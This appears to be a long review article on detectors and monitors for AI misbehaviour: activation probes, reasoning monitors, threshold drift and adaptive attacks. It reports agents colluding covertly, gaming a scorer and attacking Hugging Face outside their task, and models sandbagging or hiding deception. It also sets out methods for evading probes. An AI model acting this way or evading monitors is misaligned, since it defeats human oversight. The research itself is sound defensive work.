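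The tests were more realistic and included scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that the AUROC was above 0.998 when deceptive responses were compared with control responses, and that a threshold that flagged 1% of the control responses missed 4% of the deceptive ones on one dataset.

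Natarajan and colleagues then trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a dataset in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, but 0.518, close to chance, on deliberate underperformance. When the model was under pressure to misstate known facts, the AUROC was 0.374, meaning that an honest answer received a higher deception score than a dishonest one about 63% of the time.

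The activations did contain the information needed, since probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The direction learned from pretended dishonesty was a poor match for other kinds. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and choosing the best one for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They chose after seeing the test results, so that figure is an upper limit for these probes. A single probe chosen beforehand reached 0.721.

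A developer would therefore like to train on real examples of strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve an aim, but these are scarce. A false answer may be an honest mistake, so someone has to establish what the model knew. MASK, one of the benchmarks in these tests, does this with a separate question about the model's beliefs. Successful deception also goes unnoticed and unlabeled, and the cases that are discovered are probably the clumsier ones. Researchers therefore instruct models to deceive or place them in situations that encourage it. None of the datasets described here consists of cases in which developers caught a model deceiving them during ordinary work, so good results don't show how many such cases a probe would catch.

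### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues chose a target with more available data. Their probes look for high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, for instance about a medical problem. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labeled the six other datasets used for testing, which included medical notes, mental-health conversations and prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The researchers removed ambiguous cases and made half of each dataset high-stakes, which makes the task easier than sorting real traffic.

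The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. In a service with ten such cases in a million, the probe would find about four and raise 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe should not be used alone when false alarms directly affect users.

Individual words caused some errors. A question about leaving through an "emergency exit" to collect a food delivery scored as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved results considerably, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may not exist for dangerous behavior. Their tests concern what conversations are about, not misconduct by the model, and they leave detecting scheming,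 in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to future work.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of probes for a product already in use. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on short prompts and conversations and tested them under distribution shift, including on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

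A basic linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which hides a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score finds the request, but a long harmless prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm.

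The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

s = max over t of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ a learned weight for its importance. One unusual token then has less influence, while a short harmful passage still stands out. The full probe combines ten such sets of scores and weights.

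The table gives the share of attacks missed, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless prompts flagged. The attention probe uses learned weights over the whole text.

| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks in very long prompts | Harmless very long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 0.5% |
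| Attention probe | 10% | 36% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
| Highest token scores | 10% | 21% | 8% | 0% | 82% |
| Highest ten-token window | 9% | 26% | 2% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 9% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

A developer who tested only short attacks would have seen little difference between these detectors. Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Passing only uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than using Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide.

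The window probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten, and Flash missed 21%. That model rewrote each request only once and did not revise it after a failure, though Kramár and colleagues call the test adaptive. They say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of real adaptive attacks. Their findings still informed probes that Google has put into Gemini products.

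### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes prompts, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in various ways and ran the same probes again.

Quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, lowered it that much in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information degraded most.

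Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still present but had moved. Duan repaired the old probes by running unlabeled texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though by a lenient standard. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70.

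An update can also make a threshold flag too many harmless items without affecting AUROC. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful items still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but more of the harmless ones cross the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items flags about 15% after all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations.

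Shire and Kim measured a change of this size in practice. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates, which gave 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the operator of the service with a million interactions would face about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison with such a failure, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of the 18.

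Mapping the activations back often left the false positive rate well off target. Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler repair. They ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and set a new threshold, which restored the rate in all nine comparisons from the first part of the study. This requires no new labels, but an operator still needs harmful examples to check how many attacks the probe catches afterwards.

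Routine variation in how the model is run is much less of a problem. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed the numerical precision and the number of texts processed together. For the same prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. The rate rose to 12.9% for answers that the model worded differently under the changed settings, since the probe was then applied to a different text.

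### Good rankings and poor alarms

Thresholds can fail even if the model stays the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. MTK, a recent detector, then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Real prompts are more varied, and many scored higher than the curated ones.

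Setting the thresholds on real prompts reduced false positives but exposed large gaps in detection. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to the harmful request, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but their scores were clustered just below the threshold, so they did not trigger an alarm.

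At a false positive rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families. Adding examples resembling SAA to MTK's reference data raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 79% to 73–76%. On Mistral, the same change lowered that average from 47% to 10–14%. Fixing a detector's weakness against one known attack may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

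Tehabsim and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their threat model. Their attackers submit only published jailbreaks, so an adaptive attacker could do at least as well.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, create a further problem because a monitor may check them repeatedly. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

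1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, Gao calculates a 40% chance after ten checks and a 64% chance after twenty. An operator who wants few interrupted tasks must therefore set a much stricter threshold for each check.

Gao tested this with an agent that encountered planted instructions while working. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and Gao used a probe to predict whether the agent would follow the instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.922 on individual attempts. At a threshold meant to cause false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. Still, a monitor that detected 8% of such cases would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to cause false alarms in 10% of cases, caused them in 19%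 and 20%.

### Monitors that read reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. A second language model, the monitor, can read this text together with the actions and score how suspicious they are. For example, if an agent is supposed to repair a program, its reasoning may reveal a plan to change the test that the program fails. The monitor can point to that passage, whereas a probe gives only a number. The monitor also doesn't need a large set of labeled examples, because developers can describe in words what it should look for, though they still need examples to set a threshold and measure how much it misses.

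An operator can run such a monitor on stored records or make the agent wait for approval before each action. Reviewing stored records does not delay the task but may detect harm only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company supervises its own use of its models, and covers both later review and immediate blocking.

Natarajan and colleagues cite research in which models reasoned in ways their chains of thought did not reveal. Training can make written reasoning less reliable if it rewards reasoning that merely looks good to a grader. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists exposing reasoning to such grading "quite a lot" among the events that Anthropic disclosed. Probes do not depend on written reasoning, but Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that models can partly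 alter the activations that probes read.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

The number of incidents a monitor finds is hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's miss rate. Three detected incidents suggest a total of about five if the monitor catches 60% of all misconduct, or about sixty if it catches 5%. Developers can measure the miss rate on staged misconduct, but a model that deliberately hides its behavior may be harder to catch.

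This uncertainty affects Anthropic's report, which covers February to July 2026. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment (harmful aims that testing has not revealed) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably or possibly prevent a catastrophe if the company were wrong. Monitoring supports the last claim. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological threats.

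In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

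Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot exercise that uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

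## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight

The record of federated learning is evidence about AI oversight only where the two rest on the same assumptions. The studies of AI systems below were not designed to test that parallel, so the comparison is an inference, even where the measurements on both sides are good.

### Harm inside the normal range

Geometric separation failed in federated learning because an update could do damage while staying within the spread of honest ones, as in *A Little Is Enough*. Linear probes rely on a similar assumption, that harmful requests produce activations separable from those of harmless ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this assumption on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The probe had an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

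They then attacked the probe with a program that put sentences from a fixed pool of 30 in front of each request, recombined the most promising versions over 30 generations, and favored versions that the probe let through. The probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts. These prompts scored, on average, 66.4 points lower than the plain requests, and the highest score, −10.5, was below the threshold of −5.2.

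Federated learning and activation probes differ in ways that partly offset each other. A hostile client chooses every coordinate of its update, while someone who sends a prompt can change the activations only through words, which should make evading a probe harder. But a client's update does the damage directly, so keeping it close to the honest average limits how far it can move the model in one round. An ordinary probe score doesn't limit harm in this way. The score w·h + b measures the activations h only along the direction w, so any change at right angles to w leaves it the same. If h has 4,000 entries, 3,999 independent directions have no effect on the score. A prompt can therefore get an ordinary score and still produce a fully harmful answer.

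For the same reason, a defeated probe does not prove that harmful and harmless activations overlap, because another direction may still separate them. Natarajan and colleagues fitted probes to each of their deception datasets and found good separation in nearly all of them, but none of those datasets included anyone searching for activations that every probe would miss. It is still unknown whether an attacker, or a model, can remove every direction a defender might use.

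Harmless prompts vary, as honest clients' data does in federated learning, and this variation can also cause false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. A second probe, at an earlier layer, separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting the topic.

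### Detectors that fail together

Robust aggregation needs an honest majority because hostile updates influence the same result as honest ones. If any detector in a group can block an item on its own, the requirement is easier to meet, because only one detector has to catch each attack.

How often that happens depends on whether the detectors miss the same things. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks. If their misses coincide, the three together still miss 10%. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, whose misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

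p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

With both miss rates at 10%, this is 1% for ρ = 0, 5.5% for ρ = 0.5 and 10% for ρ = 1.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards:

- a filter for improbable text
- a statistic for odd tokens
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier for prompts and answers
- the two probes
- an instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that alters the prompt at random several times and follows the majority of the results

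They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and ran everything three times.

The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment gives no evidence that similarities between particular designs were the cause. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the lists of requests that got through had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model produced lists with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that figure by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. Some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defense, and controlling for this removed 71% of the association.

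The two researchers also attacked the safeguards as one system.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Strongest single safeguard, leaving out the guard model | 65% |
| Six safeguards without the guard model, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The same six, attacked together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven, attacked together | 2% |

The prediction counts a request as successful only if it got past all six safeguards in the separate tests. It put the gain from combining them at 17 points over the strongest safeguard, but the actual gain was 7. Combining filters had also fallen short in federated learning, where the attack in *A Little Is Enough* got past both stages of Bulyan.

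Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, and how much it protected depended on the attack. In a second attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model rewrite the requests. This attack used about a thirtieth as many attempts but succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model barely reduced its success rate.

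When any single safeguard could block a prompt, the full set refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts in another harmless collection. These results come from small models and single prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that they hold for the largest systems.

### Twelve hundred copies

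In federated learning, the effort needed to break into each device limits the number of hostile clients. But copies of one AI model share the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to misbehave may lead most of the others to do the same.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. About 1,200 of the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to fool the program that would score their work.

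About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

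No safeguard that depends on an honest majority would have worked within that group. However, the incident does not show how often isolated copies fail together, because these agents could persuade one another. They were also not acting as monitors, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cyberattack classifiers for the test. METR thinks those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

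The investigation itself ran into the problem of shared failures. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts because they had about 1,300 very long ones and only six days. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, its summary of a malicious code submission did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of commands. These were small and obvious tests, but a monitor that reads such records relies on them being genuine.

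### Who learns the detector's verdict

Adaptive attacks require some knowledge of the defense or some feedback from it, and the opponents of an AI detector differ widely in both.

| Opponent | Knowledge of the detector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile client in federated learning | Often assumed to know the rule | The new shared model, whenever the server selects the client |
| Outside user of a chatbot | Published descriptions | Whether the system blocked the message, until the company closes the account |
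| Deployed model that never sees the detector | General knowledge of how developers monitor models | None, if isolation works |
| Model trained against the detector's score | None needed | Every training step |

An outside user is the closest match to a hostile client. For AISI's automated attack, a block-or-pass signal was enough.

A model trained against a detector can learn to fool it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) discusses this problem for "helpers", the models that developers use to train or check a main model. If the helper's score is part of what training rewards, training keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that merely fool the helper. This can happen without the main model intending to deceive. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker also trained a model against a detector, but there the attacker wrote the training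 objective, and here the developer does.

FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high when a helper supplies the training signal and as low to medium when developers use it only for auditing. These ratings are subjective, and the essay warns that even auditing can create some pressure to exploit the helper, for example if developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run. Suppose a detector misses 5% of misaligned models. If a developer trains 20 such models independently and discards each one that the detector flags, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer may then release a misaligned model even though nobody attacked the detector.

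The record of adaptive attacks is least relevant to a deployed model that has never encountered the detector. If that model is not trying to evade anything, a static evaluation on realistic examples can be informative, and distribution shift is the main concern. A model with long-term aims might try to pass the test, but FAR.AI expects this to be difficult without trial and error or detailed knowledge of the test.

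Several copies can get around that limit by sharing what they learn. The agents in the OpenAI incident could not observe the scoring program, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. So some left scripts behind to detect when the scorer read a file and report it to the message board. At least one script recovered the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which helped the other agents but not the one that had left the script. Within the period that METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

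### Repair in the game of Go

Operators of AI classifiers can retrain them when a new attack appears, so a successful attack need not keep working. The best evidence on whether retraining can keep pace with attackers comes from Go, a board game that programs have long played better than humans.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a loop of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then capturing the loop, a threat that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. One of the researchers learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

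KataGo's developers began training it on examples of such positions, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker further against the retrained program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defense. Its winning strategy was a slight variant of the old one. The developers added more examples in February 2024, but another variant still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move.

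Tseng and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders in alternation for nine rounds. Each new defender could beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker beat the last defender 42% of the time at the same depth of search. That attacker had used 26% as much compute as the defender. A Go program with a different kind of neural network lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker, so the original network design did not cause the vulnerability.

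Repairing a known weakness took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. The attacker still used less compute overall than the defender, presumably because the defender's total includes learning Go. The repairs failed because they did not generalize to variants of the attack that, to a person, look like the same trick and are equally easy to avoid.

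AI companies have some advantages over the defenders in these experiments, who had to leave each program unchanged while the attacker practiced on it without limit. A company can retrain its classifier and close accounts during an attack. Suppose attackers need 20 days to find each new attack, and the company needs 5 days to notice and repair it. The system is then vulnerable for 5 days in every 25, or 20% of the time. Slower attackers or faster repairs reduce that share, but an attack that nobody notices can keep working indefinitely. Misconduct by a model that hides its behavior could go unnoticed in the same way.

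### One missed action

A federated server can tolerate missing some malicious updates, because norm bounding and averaging dilute them and later training on honest clients' updates may undo part of the damage.

If an agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes a secret, nothing dilutes the effect of that action. A monitor that misses only 1% of such actions will probably let at least one through in 100 attempts, assuming the misses are independent.

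Harm that takes many steps is easier to stop. Suppose a plan needs 20 suspicious steps and a single alarm ends it. A monitor that misses half of all suspicious steps would let the whole plan through about once in a million times, again assuming the misses are independent. If the misses have a common cause, such as a style of writing that the monitor always rates as harmless, the plan could get through as often as one time in two. The tolerable miss rate therefore depends on whether the harm is reversible and how many independent chances the monitor has to notice it.

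### How much robustness oversight needs

FAR.AI argued in 2023 that helper models will be exploitable by default. According to its essay, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack, and the Go results showed that greater ability does not remove the weakness. A main model that exploits its helpers during training may score well but end up with the wrong aims. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI favored alignment methods that still work when helpers are faulty over trying to make every helper robust.

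Critics of the essay thought that it overstated the threat. In the usual method of training a chatbot, people rate its answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot trains on the predictions. If the chatbot finds answers that fool the reward model, human raters see those answers, and their ratings correct it. The critics argued that the reward model therefore has to be accurate only on what the current chatbot does, not robust to every possible attack. They saw poor robustness as a problem of sample efficiency, meaning that developers need more human ratings. They expected larger models to need fewer, and saw a strong commercial incentive to reduce the number further. They also thought that a fooled reward model would usually make the product less useful rather than dangerous. Shejwalkar and colleagues made a related point about federated learning when they asked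 for tests against realistic attackers.

Defenders of the essay answered that the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially if each exploit required its own correction. The Go experiments, published later, partly support that concern, since repairs did not carry over to close variants. The defenders also feared that even briefly rewarding bad behavior could strengthen a part of the model that later learns to hide. Both sides agreed that training is much safer with continued human ratings than with a reward model that nobody updates.

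They disagreed mainly about errors that people can correct afterwards. The critics assume that no single mistake is catastrophic and that human raters are not themselves fooled. Their argument does not cover a filter that must block one irreversible action, which they treated as a separate problem. It therefore applies better to training signals than to the last check before an agent acts. FAR.AI, however, rated the risk higher for training signals than for audits.

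A third view is that imperfect detectors are useful because they make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the Go research, reports that finding new attacks took more computing power than finding attacks on the undefended program. One new attacker beat the defender from the nine-round contest 81% of the time when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when it searched 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The original attacker had beaten the undefended program 97% of the time at 4,096 positions per move. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that a second detector helps whenever it blocks anything the first one lets through, even if their failures are correlated.

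The protection gained by making exploits harder to find depends on who has to do the extra work. If every attacker has to find an exploit independently, a tenfold increase in effort may deter most of them. If one attacker can publish a universal jailbreak, the rest need almost no effort. When a developer trains a model against a detector's score, the search for exploits uses the developer's own compute.

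## 2025–2026: How a detector can be tested against unlisted attacks

If a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test, the tester can use Gao's calculation for false positives to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to attacks drawn independently from the same source as those 300.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker who gets 300 independent tries against a detector with a 1% miss rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that every try fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

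Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent in practice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Prompt injections from an adaptive attack program succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Presumably the attacks almost always failed against some targets and succeeded quickly against others.

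### An attacker who waits for the certificate

Both calculations assume that the opponent behaves the same way during the test and after it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyzes an opponent who does not. An evaluator watches a robot or an AI agent perform tasks and notes whether each one ends with a harmful event. Once the evidence for a low event rate is strong enough, the evaluator issues an irrevocable certificate and stops inspecting. The attacker can tamper with what the system reads, such as the text a tool returns, and can see when the certificate is issued. Until then the attacker does nothing, so the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce.

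Let S₀ be the number of tasks the evaluator needs to certify an unattacked system, n the total number of tasks, and v the probability of a harmful event in a task under attack. The expected number of harmful events after certification is then

v · E[max(0, n − S₀)]

If the certificate always comes after 10 of 40 tasks and v is 0.9, the attacker causes 27 events on average. The proof is that the attacked and unattacked systems produce the same record up to the certificate, so the evaluator certifies both at the same moment. The attacker then acts on all 30 remaining tasks.

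Testing for longer does not help if the certificate permits H further tasks without inspection. If unattacked systems have an event rate of p and receive a certificate with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacker can cause at least

H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

additional events. With H = 1,000, v = 0.5, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, that is about 466. A stricter statistical test leaves this bound unchanged as long as it still certifies most harmless systems.

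Singh tried the strategy on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as online banking while reading data that may contain planted instructions. All 48 assessed runs received a certificate. Singh then continued each run for four tasks with the attack and four without it. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

In another experiment, the attacker was a language model instructed to cause violations, and it had to guess whether the assessment was over. Before each task it received a hint that was right 80% of the time. It put the probability that the assessment had ended at 7% on average during the assessment and 74% afterwards, compared with 14% and 49% when the hints were random. Useful hints raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per run, but the increase is no longer statistically clear if incomplete runs are counted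 in the least favorable way.

The theorem no longer applies if the evaluator keeps watching and can revoke the certificate, or if the operator cuts off the attacker's access. Singh's monitor counts harmful events after certification and permanently shuts the system down when the count becomes too improbable under a preset reference rate. The number of events above that rate then grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the attacker does, so a hundred times as many tasks allow about ten times as many extra events.

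In a trial with 24 tasks per run, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. Part of the reduction came from stopping early, because the average run lasted about 12 of the 24 tasks. The guarantee requires a trustworthy record of harmful events, and the monitor cannot reverse damage done before the alarm.

### Five ways to look beyond the list

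Nobody can draw a random sample from attacks that nobody has invented. The available methods approach the problem indirectly.

| Method | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding whole families of attacks from training | The detector generalizes to some unfamiliar attacks | The withheld families are still known ones |
| Automated search against the deployed detector | This search finds nothing within its budget | A different search may succeed |
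| Independent human red team with a stated budget | These people need more than that budget | The result depends on their skill, access and pay |
| Reporting the cost of a successful attack | Attackers with fewer resources will probably fail | One published attack removes the cost for everyone else |
| Retesting after each update | Earlier results still hold for the new version | Repeating an old list of attacks is still a static evaluation |

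Nayan, Ji and colleagues used the first method in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for series of related questions intended to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote. They trained it repeatedly, each time omitting one family of attacks and then testing on that family. On average it caught 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms.

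This test is harder than one in which every attack family also appears in training, but it covered only four families. Even if those four were a random sample of all possible families, success on all four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 53% of families defeating the detector, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%.

Testing on more attack families can reveal failures that are not visible in the average. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe on twelve families absent from its training data. On Llama 3, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 68% of attacks on average but none of the SAA suffix attacks.

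Nayan and colleagues also ran AdvGuard against two attack programs that revise their questions after seeing the chatbot's responses. The programs recovered an exact copy of the system prompt in at most 1% of cases. But the threat model excludes attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, which would break up the series that AdvGuard looks for.

Automated search comes closer to a real adaptive attack, but the attacks it can find depend on the changes the program can make. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people succeeded where the program had failed.

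Human testers also miss attacks, especially if they built the defense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends using a red team separate from the defense's developers and giving it extra advantages, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use a red team's effort to estimate risk. Each member tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. When members would normally be banned, the developer lets them keep their accounts but adds the time they would have needed to get new ones. A second team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

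The developer then compares this curve with how long people who want to cause harm would be willing to work. For example, if someone is prepared to spend 300 hours on a plan and getting past the safeguards takes 200, only 100 remain for everything else. The developer adds up the chances of success for all such people, with and without the AI system, and the difference is the risk the system adds. Several inputs, including how long people would be willing to work, are expert judgments, and the example covers only novices with less than $30,000.

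Because an attack can suddenly become much easier, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. The developer must act before the estimated risk passes a set limit. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for the repair, an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer would need.

Shire and Kim found that updating the watched model can upset a detector's threshold. A small change to the detector itself can do the same. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the MTK detector's reference examples and kept the same test prompts. On Mistral, the share of SAA attacks caught ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the draw. They also repeated MTK's published evaluation with 50 random seeds. The seed in the released code gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion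 about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but results from a single run can overstate a detector's performance.

### Checking actions instead of words

Some defenses put a program between an agent and its tools to check every action against a set of rules, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. If the rules forbid payments to unknown accounts, a planted instruction can still lead the agent to attempt one, but the program will block it. An attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

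In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for these defenses came from fixed benchmarks, and proposed a protocol for adaptive tests. The attacker knows the rules and may try several approaches:

- optimizing text against the monitor
- forging the labels that record where data came from
- tricking the user into approving an action
- leaking information through side channels

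Testers report how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defense adds.

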